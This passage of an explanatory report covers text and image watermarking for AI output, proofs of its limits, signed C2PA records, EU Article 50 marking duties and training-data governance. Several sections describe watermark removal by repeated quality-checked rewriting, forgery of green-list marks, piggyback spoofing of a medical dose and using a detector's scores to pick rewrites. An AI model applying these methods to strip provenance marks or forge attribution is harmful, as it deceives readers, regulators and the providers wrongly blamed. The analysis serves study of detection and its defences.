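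The simulation shows how much a verdict can depend on a text's predictability. At 1,600 tokens and 15% replacement, the detector gave no verdict on 5% of one group of texts but on 52% of a more predictable group. The simulation's percentages don't transfer to Claude or Gemini, because it used artificial word probabilities and one tournament round, while SynthID-Text generally uses 30 rounds and gets more evidence from each token.

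### Why no watermark survives every rewrite

Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of Claude's watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested how well a green-list watermark survives rewriting in passages of about 300 tokens. The detector, set to a 1% false-positive rate, caught 99.8% of watermarked passages before rewriting. It caught 80.7% or 54.6% after one pass through a rewriting model, depending on the model, and fewer than 20% after five passes. Human raters judged that 70% of a sample of one model's rewrites preserved the content well.

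A better watermark might survive this treatment. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that no watermark can survive every such treatment if certain premises hold. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the answer significantly worse. Their proof that strong watermarks are impossible has four premises:

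- The detector has a low false-positive rate, so for any given text, few of the possible keys would cause a false alarm.
- The attacker can judge quality, meaning whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes, and at least some minimum share of them preserve quality.
- A long enough series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, without getting stuck in one group of answers or in a fixed cycle.

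An attacker can remove a watermark by changing a model's answer repeatedly, keeping each change only if the answer is still good enough. Just as enough shuffling erases the original order of a pack of cards, enough changes leave an answer that no longer depends on the watermark's key. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than any other unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking method.

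The simplest version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about 45% against a detector with a 10% false-positive rate. The rate is this low because the last premise covers only answers of at least median quality, which excludes about half of the starting points. If the premise holds for nearly all answers, the success rate approaches 90%.

The final answer may mean something different from the original. Zhang and colleagues note that a student doesn't need a paraphrase of a watermarked essay, only another essay that would get the same grade. Someone who wants to spread a particular false claim has less freedom because the answer must contain it, though a claim can usually be worded in many ways.

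Zhang and colleagues also tried the approach on three watermarks in 200-token passages by Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The average *z*-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7, all below the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 rated the results only slightly worse than the originals. The model that made the changes was much weaker than Llama 2. When GPT-4 compared passages this model had written alone with Llama 2's, it strongly preferred Llama 2's in all 40 cases. The attacker therefore got better unmarked text than the weaker model could have written by itself.

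The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only a specified kind and amount of change. Zhang and colleagues consider these useful for keeping a company's own output out of its training data and for making casual cheating less convenient. The theorem also does not cover prompts with a single acceptable answer, but a model cannot watermark its answer to such a prompt. The theorem measures the attacker's work by the number of changes needed to erase all trace of the starting point. It gives no figure for real prose, so removing a watermark could still take a lot of work.

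Zhang and colleagues expect more capable models to make their premises easier to meet. They argue, without proof, that judging an answer is easier than writing one. They add that an attacker could ask the watermarked model itself to act as judge. They also imagine a model so capable that it can obey an extra condition that only one good answer satisfies. Such a condition would leave the model no choices in which to hide a watermark.

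Attackers need a judge that can recognise quality at the level of the marked model. A weak judge might accept damage to a legal brief that a lawyer would notice at once. Better open-weight models provide better judges, but they also make the procedure less necessary, because anyone with an unmarked model almost as good as the marked one can have it write the text.

### A numerical limit from coding theory

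*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much damage a watermark can survive, without assuming that the attacker can judge quality. It treats the watermark as a string of symbols from an alphabet of size *q* and supposes that the attacker changes each symbol independently. If more than a fraction 1 − 1/*q* of the symbols are changed, no detector can reliably recognise the watermark and still reject unrelated content. For a string of bits, *q* is 2, so the limit is half the symbols.

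Replacing every bit of a watermarked string with the result of a coin toss changes about half the bits and leaves a completely random string, with no trace of the key. A detector will therefore flag such strings only as often as it flags random strings that never carried a watermark. Even a very poor detector, which wrongly flags half of all random strings, would miss about half of the damaged ones.

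Francati and colleagues construct a simple code that allows detection at any rate of change below the limit. Christ and Gunn's watermark already comes arbitrarily close to the limit for independent changes to bits. Within this model, no watermark can tolerate a rate above the limit.

The limit applies to the hidden symbols and may be a poor guide to visible words. If each symbol were a token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula would put the limit at 99.999% of tokens. Watermarks that depend on preceding tokens fade long before that limit.

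An edit can destroy an image's watermark while leaving the picture almost unchanged to the eye. Francati and colleagues tested a watermark that hides a string of bits in the starting noise of an image generator. Noise, blur and heavy compression changed at most 34% of the recovered bits, and the watermark survived even when these edits visibly degraded the picture. One routine edit with almost no visible effect changed about half the bits, and the software could not recover the hidden string in any of more than 1,000 tests. Removing a text watermark usually takes far more extensive changes, which a reader could see by comparing the two versions.

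### A limit on any detector

Many detectors look for typical AI writing instead of a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues prove a limit on both kinds of detector that depends on the total variation distance between human and machine text. To define this distance, take any set of texts and compare the probability that each source produces a text in that set. The distance is the largest difference across all possible sets. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

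The limit concerns the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of a detector. This area is the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If *D* is the total variation distance, then

area under the ROC curve ≤ ½ + *D* − *D*²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, the area under a detector's ROC curve is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The detector's catch rate can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than that distance, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. To catch 90% at the same false-positive rate, it needs a distance of at least 0.89.

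Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that more text increases the distance between machine and human writing. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of machine passages and 40% of human ones, with no other difference between them. The distance is 0.2 for one passage. For 100 independent passages from the same source, it is about 0.96, and the limit on the area under the ROC curve rises above 0.99. As long as the two sources differ at all, enough independent samples will separate them. This helps someone checking a news site with hundreds of articles, but not a teacher with one short essay. Passages in a single document also tend to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than independent ones.

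A watermark gets around the problem by deliberately making machine text different from human text. To someone with the key, the difference can be very large, and the limit then allows almost perfect detection. Rewriting the text makes the difference smaller again.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection without a watermark to get harder as models imitate people better. They found that the estimated distance between human text and text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, shrank as the model's size increased, but they acknowledge that the true distance is extremely hard to estimate. Today's assistants, however, have extra training that gives them distinctive habits. Anthropic mentions that AI models use the word "quietly" more than one might expect. Such habits keep their text further from human text until a user asks for a different style.

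### Forgery as a separate failure

A forged watermark leads a detector to attribute text to a provider whose model did not write it. Someone could forge one on abusive or dangerous text to damage the provider's reputation. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, explain that the usual false-positive guarantee does not protect against forgery because it assumes the writer's words are chosen independently of the watermarking key. A forger can study watermarked answers or the detector's results and choose words accordingly.

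Sadasivan and colleagues showed that a simple green-list watermark can be forged. They collected many watermarked answers, estimated which words were green after which others, and helped people write sentences to match. The detector's area under the ROC curve fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, which means it almost always scored the forged human text higher than genuine model output.

Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) found in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* that SynthID-Text is harder to forge than older green-list schemes but easier to remove. One reason is the length of its window, the number of preceding tokens used to score each token. With a window of four tokens, each context recurs rarely, so outsiders learn the pattern slowly, but each edit spoils five scores instead of the two it would spoil with a window of one.

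A forger can also start from a genuine answer and change a crucial detail. Replacing one token to alter the dose in a 400-token medical answer affects only five of the 400 scores, so the detector will still attribute the text to the provider. This attack, known as piggyback spoofing, works because the watermark survives editing. A watermark that broke at the first change would prevent the attack, but it would also disappear whenever someone corrected a typo.

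*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts two watermark signals in the same text. The first uses a window of a single token and survives most edits. In the paper's experiments, the second used all the preceding text, so one change disrupted it from that point on. If both signals are strong, the detector reports that the text is intact. If only the first remains, it reports tampering, and if the first is missing, it reports no watermark. On two small models, the method's tampering detection rate was more than 66 percentage points higher than that of the best single-signal method.

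The design has weaknesses. Changing the last sentence leaves almost all of the fragile signal in place. An accurate quotation from the middle of an answer lacks the text before it, so the detector would probably report tampering. The detector also doesn't distinguish a corrected comma from an altered dose.

Even an intact watermark can mislead readers about where a text came from, because a model can add one while rephrasing somebody else's work. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, had models do this to existing books and encyclopedia articles so that owners could trace copies. The watermarks were strongly detectable and the texts mostly kept their meaning, though the method worked less well on code. A person could similarly write a libellous article, have a chatbot rephrase it, and cite the watermark as evidence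 that the chatbot invented the libel, when the watermark shows only that the chatbot chose the words.

### Public detectors and secret keys

The text watermarks that companies use today rely on the same secret key to mark text and to detect the mark. If a company published the key, anyone could check a text, but they could also forge the watermark or find out which words to change to remove it. If the company keeps the key secret, outsiders have to take the company's word on whether a text is watermarked.

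A company can instead keep the key and let people submit texts for checking. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would soon offer such a service. But an attacker can learn from each answer. When Sadasivan and colleagues used the detector's scores to choose among rewritten versions, detection fell from 99.8% to 4%. Limits on who may use a detector and how often make such attacks harder, but they also exclude some people with good reasons to check a text.

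Digital signatures could help prevent forgery. The signer signs with a private key and publishes a different key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one. But ordinary signatures fail if even one character changes, so they make poor watermarks for text that people edit. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) analyses unforgeable watermarks that anyone can detect, and shows that they lose all guarantees of robustness if someone changes the opening block of a signed passage.

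Lin and colleagues construct the first watermark that cannot be noticed without a key, that survives the replacement of a limited number of symbols, and that nobody can forge, even when the detection key is public. It uses a new type of signature that remains valid for texts close to the signed one. As is standard in cryptography, the proof assumes that forgers have limited computing power. The proof covers replaced symbols but not insertions or deletions, which are common in editing.

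Their definition of forgery also excludes piggyback spoofing, such as changing one dose in a medical answer, because the altered text is still close to the original. In such cases, their detector can recover the model's original passage. A reader could then compare the two versions and judge whether the change matters, without relying on a score.

### Watermarks in open-weight models

With an open-weight model, the software that chooses each token, and so adds the watermark, runs on the user's computer. The user can replace it with software that uses ordinary random sampling, which produces text of the same quality with no watermark and no need for rewriting.

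Developers can avoid this by training the watermark into the weights, so that the model produces marked text even with ordinary software. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that such watermarks can come close to the quality and detectability of those added during generation. But users can also change the weights, and *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested how well such a watermark survives further training. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught 70% of marked texts after 300 training steps and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier methods. A 5% false-positive rate is also far too high to support most accusations of AI use.

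Users may unintentionally weaken the watermark when they modify the model. *OpenStamp* (2026) examines common changes such as compressing a model to save memory or training it to follow instructions. After instruction training, a watermark can remain strong in general text but weaken in the model's answers to instructions. A developer who tests only general text could therefore overestimate how well the watermark works in chatbots that others build from the model.

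A better watermarking method would protect only future releases. People can keep using the unmarked open models they have already downloaded, both to write new text and to rewrite marked text from other models.

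## Signed file records and the legal duty to mark AI content

Plain text can carry a mark only in its words. Image, audio and video files can also hold metadata, which is information about the file such as the date or camera model, and a generator can add a signed record of its work there. The main standard for these records, usually called Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. European law has required AI providers to mark generated content since August 2026. The accompanying code of practice calls for both a signed record and a watermark on most media, because the record is precise but easily lost and a watermark lasts longer, though it carries less information.

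### What a signature on a file proves

When an image generator finishes a picture, its software writes a short record, which C2PA calls a manifest. The record can name the company and the system, give the time, and describe what the system did, such as creating the picture or removing an object from a photograph. If the picture started from other files, the record can list them as ingredients.

The software then runs the picture through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The software adds the hash to the record and signs the record with the company's private key. It also attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the company.

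Anyone with the right program can check the file without asking the company. The program recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record, tests the signature with the public key, and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted authorities. If all three checks pass, someone with access to the company's key signed the record, and neither the record nor the picture has changed since. Unlike a watermark detector's result, which is sometimes wrong by chance, a signature can be forged only with a stolen key or a break in the cryptography.

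A valid signature doesn't make the content true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing a generated picture. A dishonest signer with a valid certificate can describe a generated picture as a photograph. Even an honest record may mislead a careless reader. Claude attaches a credential to image files that it makes or processes, so a genuine photograph that someone converted to another format with Claude could have one and be mistaken for a generated picture.

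### Why the record disappears and the watermark may not

Everyday use can remove or invalidate a file's signed record, even when nobody means to hide anything. A screenshot is a new file made from what the screen displays, so it does not include the original's metadata. A program that changes a picture's format may drop the record, and if it copied the record unchanged, the hash would no longer match. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) names resizing, uploads and downloads as other causes of loss.

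A watermark in the pixels has a better chance of surviving because it is part of the picture. In a simple version, a secret key assigns each pixel +1 or −1 at random. The software makes the +1 pixels one brightness level lighter and the −1 pixels one level darker, on a scale of 256 levels, which viewers won't notice. The detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from every pixel, multiplies each result by the pixel's +1 or −1, and adds everything up. In an unmarked picture the total is close to zero compared with its usual variation. In a marked picture each pixel adds 1 on average. If brightness varies with a standard deviation of 50 levels, the total for *n* pixels is about

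√*n* / 50

standard deviations above the chance level. A picture of a million pixels scores 20, and a quarter of it still scores 10. The 200-token text in the green-list example scored only 4.2, because a picture has far more places to hide a signal.

The calculation assumes that the detector can match each pixel to its place in the pattern. Cropping, resizing and rotation move the pixels relative to the pattern, so a practical system has to find the alignment again or use a pattern that tolerates such shifts. SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, uses trained neural networks to embed and detect its image marks. Audio watermarks also spread small changes through a recording. A routine edit erased an image watermark in Francati and colleagues' tests, so how well any of these marks survives editing should be measured rather than assumed.

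### One image from generator to social platform

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded metro station. OpenAI attaches a C2PA record and embeds a SynthID watermark, as it has for images since May 2026. If she downloads the picture and submits it to OpenAI's public checker for images, audio and PDFs, the checker should find both.

She then posts the picture on a social network, whose software compresses it to save space. If the software does not support C2PA, the record disappears. If it does, it can read the record before compressing the picture, show users a label, and sign a new record that lists the original as an ingredient. The watermark will probably survive in either case.

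A friend takes a screenshot of the picture and submits it to OpenAI's checker. The checker finds no signed record but probably still detects the watermark. If so, he learns that an OpenAI tool probably processed the picture, though not when or how. If he had cropped and filtered the picture until the watermark was gone too, the checker would have found neither mark and would report no conclusion, because the picture may once have had both.

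Most people who see the picture will never run a checker, so a company can fully meet its legal duty while someone who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The documentation engineer Brittney Ball (2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. OpenAI also lets users request a visible watermark, but someone who wants to deceive others won't ask for one.

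### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider outside the EU has the same duty if people use its system's output in the EU. The duty does not cover source code, very short strings of characters, or output that only machines process. It also does not apply when a system only assists with standard editing.

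The article took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, and nobody has to mark older content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

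Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems, to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. Purely personal use is outside the Act, so the woman in Lyon can post her flooded station without a label.

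Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, finds it odd that Claude marks text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a publisher can run a fully AI-written article unlabelled. The first case concerns the provider's duty to mark AI output, and the second concerns the publisher's duty to label it visibly. Editorial control exempts the publisher from labelling the article, but the article should still contain a hidden watermark if the AI provider complied with the Act. In the proofread text, Claude may have made too few corrections for anyone to detect the watermark.

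### What the code of practice adds

Article 50 leaves the choice of technique open. The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary code written by six independent experts. The Commission and a board of member states have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways and can expect more questions from regulators. According to Anthropic, a signatory, about 190 organisations had signed by July 2026.

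The text of the code, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from June 2026, sets different requirements for different kinds of content:

| Content | Marks | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs | Signed metadata and a hidden watermark | Everyone who may see the content, usually the general public |
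| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens | A hidden watermark | Providers may restrict it to verified experts |
| Very short free-form text | None | Not applicable |

A single layer is also enough for some closed products whose output cannot leave the device. Companies may keep logs or fingerprints of what their systems produce, but these do not replace the required marks. Forensic detectors look for signs of AI generation in unmarked content. Bontcheva and colleagues judged them too immature to meet the law's requirements.

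Detectors must be free, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use. Regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and civil society groups never pay. A user can request a signed copy of the result that includes the time and a hash of the tested content, so a newspaper could later show exactly what it had checked. If a company closes and nobody replaces its detector, it must hand the detector over to the authorities so that they can still test old content.

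Providers may restrict text detectors to verified experts because text watermarks are less reliable and a weak result could mislead people. Bontcheva and colleagues intend this restriction to end once better methods exist. Verified experts include journalists, researchers and educational institutions, so a university could apply for access, but a student it accuses of using AI might have no way to repeat the test.

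The code does less about the social network in the Lyon example. Signatories must try to preserve existing metadata when their AI systems transform a file, and must forbid users to remove it. But the code only encourages signatories that run online platforms to preserve the records attached to files people upload.

Someone with a suspicious file may also have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common way to send queries to the right detector, put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, run a shared detector, or use an equivalent solution. Trying every detector increases the risk of a false positive. If ten companies' text detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, independently, nearly 10% of unmarked texts will trigger at least one of them (1 − 0.99^10).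 A signpost avoids the extra tests, though a mark that everyone can read is probably easier to find and remove.

### "As far as technically feasible"

Article 50(2) requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Regulators must also take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the state of the art. As worded, the feasibility condition applies to how well the marks must work, but not to the duty to mark. A chatbot company could hardly argue that watermarking text is infeasible when its competitors do it. But it doesn't have to produce a watermark that survives every possible rewrite, which Zhang and colleagues proved impossible under certain assumptions.

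The requirement becomes stricter as the technology improves, but neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum error rate. Signatories must measure their error rates on content of varied length and subject, and test whether marks survive ordinary processing, which for text includes paraphrase and translation. They may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of its text watermark, textGrain, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. In unedited passages about psychology, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token texts, the length at which the code's duty begins, and 95% of 400-token texts. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

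Whether 17% after editing is good enough depends on what else is feasible. A regulator would have little reason to object if no other method does better, but OpenAI would have trouble defending its figure if a competitor showed 60% on the same texts at a similar cost. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but it gave no figures for the comparison when it announced the watermark. Without a common benchmark, a regulator can't easily check such a claim.

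### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do now

Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to the EU. In early December 2026, it listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The marks apply in Anthropic's own products and, for nearly all the models, on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Those products include the coding tool Claude Code, so Anthropic also watermarks source code where the model has a free choice of words, although the Act exempts code.

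Six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably produce the watermark if a customer changes the temperature or either of two other settings that limit which tokens the model can choose. Only models released since 2 August have had watermarks from launch, so answers older models gave before watermarking was added may have no mark.

Anthropic attaches C2PA records to supported file types such as PNG and JPEG, and anyone can check them with its free Claude Content Checker. Its help page describes no watermark in the pixels. If there is none, a screenshot of a chart made with Claude would lose the image's only mark, a weakness the code's second layer should address.

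Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can request access. Some businesses that need to check their own Claude output can also request access. The company plans to widen access over time.

OpenAI has been more cautious about marking text than images and sound. It began adding C2PA records to images in 2024 and extended SynthID to audio in July 2026. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that OpenAI said then it would add textGrain to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for eligible EU users over the following weeks, but would not make watermarking a global default at launch.

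Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have to switch on the text watermark themselves. OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act*, updated in November, explains how to do this for one project or a whole organisation. A news site in Madrid may therefore publish marked text while a shop in Chicago publishes unmarked text from the same model. Organisations with a qualifying use can apply for the text detector, which OpenAI keeps off the public web because of the risk of errors.

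As in the earlier example of a university checking essays, even a low false-positive rate can lead to false accusations. Denying teachers access to the detector prevents these accusations but also leaves them unable to check essays. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Aaronson was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public still lacks effective detection tools.

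Google owns SynthID and used its text version in Gemini before the law applied. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading SynthID, and says Google is also adopting C2PA. If several large companies use the same family of watermarks, it should be easier to make their detectors work together. Massin, who heads Google's public policy work with the EU institutions, also warns that overlapping AI labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get the context they need. That objection applies mainly to visible labels, since readers don't see hidden watermarks.

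### China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in file metadata. They also require platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one, which the EU code only encourages. If the label is missing, the platform marks the content as possibly generated when the uploader declares that it is, and as suspected when the platform itself finds traces of generation. If a Chinese platform received the picture of the flooded station with its label intact, it would have to warn viewers, so they would not need to find a detector. Users can ask a provider for content without the visible label, but they must then label it themselves, and the provider must keep a log for at least six months.

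California's AI Transparency Act requires providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, let users add a visible disclosure, and offer a free public detector. The Act does not cover text, where watermarks are least reliable. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to show users any provenance data they find in a file.

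### What a missing mark means

These laws can ensure that compliant providers' systems mark their output when they produce it, but not that all machine-made text and images carry a mark. An unmarked text may come from a company that ignores the law, an older model, or an open-weight model whose user switched the watermark off. For free and open-source models, the code only requires developers to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks. The text may also be too short to hold a detectable watermark, or someone may have edited it.

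A negative result can establish little, judging by OpenAI's figures. Suppose a watermarked model wrote half of a set of 200-token texts and people wrote the other half. With an 80% detection rate and 1% false positives, an unflagged text still has a 17% chance of being machine-written. At the 17% detection rate for edited texts, the chance is 46%, barely below the 50% before the test. If nobody edited the texts but only half the machine-written ones came from that model's company, the chance would be 38%, because the detector cannot recognise another company's mark.

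If many people believed that unmarked content was made by humans, fakes with their marks removed would look more trustworthy than if no marking scheme existed. Honest people who used a marked model to translate a letter or tidy up a report would also attract suspicion.

The camera itself has to supply the evidence that it took a picture. Some manufacturers already build C2PA signing into their cameras, and California's amendment will require makers of new capture devices to offer it or something similar from 2028. A newspaper could then ask a photographer for a signed original. Billions of older cameras and phones cannot produce one, so a missing signature won't show that a picture is fake.

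## Data governance records and what they show about a model

A signed file record documents where one picture came from. Developers can keep similar records for the billions of texts and images that a model learns from, and European law now requires them to publish some of this information.

The appliedAI Institute's *Data Governance*, a guide to engineering practice, points out that Article 10 of the EU AI Act lists some required data governance practices without defining the term comprehensively. The rules and records that make up data governance cover three kinds of activity:

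- Record-keeping documents where data came from, which licence covers it, whether people agreed to its use, and how the company processed it.
- Permissions determine what the company may use. They include licences, contracts with publishers, and opt-outs, with which website owners refuse to let AI companies train on their pages.
- Interventions on content change what the model learns from, for instance by removing dangerous material.

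Obeying an opt-out also removes material from the training data, but the reason is who owns it, not what it teaches.

Website owners usually opt out in robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers (programs that download web pages) may visit a site. An owner can refuse GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, by adding two lines to the file. The file can't block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator obeys it.

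A robots.txt block does not always reflect a deliberate choice by the site's owner. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that website software and search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files, so some owners may never have looked at theirs. It also cites a finding that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. A company that obeys every opt-out could therefore lose more good journalism than misinformation, unless it also filters for quality.

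### What European law requires

Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must track where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, and look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose.

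These duties do not apply yet. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The original date for standalone systems was 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An auditor with access to its files could compare the ages of people in the training data with the ages of the applicants the software will rank. The auditor could also challenge the company's assumptions, because Article 10 requires providers to state what their data are supposed to measure. If the data are past hiring decisions, the company may be assuming that those decisions picked the best candidates. A rejected applicant could do neither,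 because companies will meet most of the Act's requirements through internal and confidential documents, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) observe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

One exception is the summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

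The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to list the main public datasets, their crawlers' names, and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Providers must also describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. They give the size of their data only in broad ranges, and the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. They don't have to disclose how much data came from each source. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether the provider used a particular work.

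OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Where the template asks for domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". A photographer can learn from the summary that OpenAI trained on crawled images, but not whether any of them came from her website. The Commission recommends that companies answer such questions on request, but they don't have to.

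OpenAI's summary is not unusual. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had listed the specific sites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't give the version, so nobody can look up which pages they took. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Better summaries are possible. In January, Blankvoort and colleagues gave an A and an A+ to the summary for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative.

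The AI Office can demand more information from model providers than the public can see. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Providers of general-purpose models must also have a copyright policy. Signatories to a voluntary code, separate from the one on marking AI content, commit to respecting opt-outs. They also agree to publish which crawlers they use and how these handle robots.txt, and to notify rightsholders of changes (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). A website owner can compare the crawlers' published names and addresses with the server's log of visits. This is a more direct check than anything in the summaries, but it detects only crawlers that identify themselves,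 and it doesn't show whether a company got the same pages from another site or from a dataset someone else collected. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply GPTBot opt-outs to public datasets too, but the owner can't confirm this.

### How complete the records are

Concluding that a model behaves well because its data were properly governed requires assuming that the records are complete and correct, that they cover the property of the data that matters for behaviour, and that this property carries over to the trained model.

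Audits of dataset licences give reason to doubt that records are complete. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that, on popular hosting sites, licences were missing more than 70% of the time and error rates exceeded 50%.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common licences that let anyone reuse a work if they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets. Even among models trained on datasets with both documents, only about 28% kept the copyright notice. Without the licence text, a developer who relies on the label may be unable to prove permission, even if the owner does not object. The problem is largely one of habit, since 74% of the software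 applications in the same audit had complete documents.

Developers also publish little about how they select and process their data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that 7 of 39 models had full documentation of data curation, while 20 had no information about measures against unsuitable training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases on 24 disclosure criteria. Releases that offered little beyond the weights met about 5 criteria on average, and those that also shared training code and data resources met about 16.

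New releases often had less documentation than their predecessors. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, Islam and Zaman found that the score fell 11 times and rose 6 times. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed the data sources and the share of training text from each, but Meta's later reports had no equivalent list. A low score shows only that a company published little. Its internal records may be much better, but outsiders can't rely on records they haven't seen.

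Even a small gap in the records can leave a lot of text undocumented. If a company had documented 99.9% of a 10-trillion-token collection, the remaining 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, or roughly 100,000 books.

### A fully licensed dataset that teaches a harmful skill

Even complete records would not be enough to prevent misuse. Suppose a company licenses every article from a virology publisher under valid contracts, records the source of each one, and has experts check the facts. A model trained on these articles could still learn things that would help someone grow a dangerous virus, because permission to use an article doesn't determine whether its contents can be misused.

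A data-quality rule would not help either, because accurate instructions are more useful to an attacker than instructions full of mistakes. Conversely, training a model on pirated cookbooks may be illegal, but it won't make the model dangerous.

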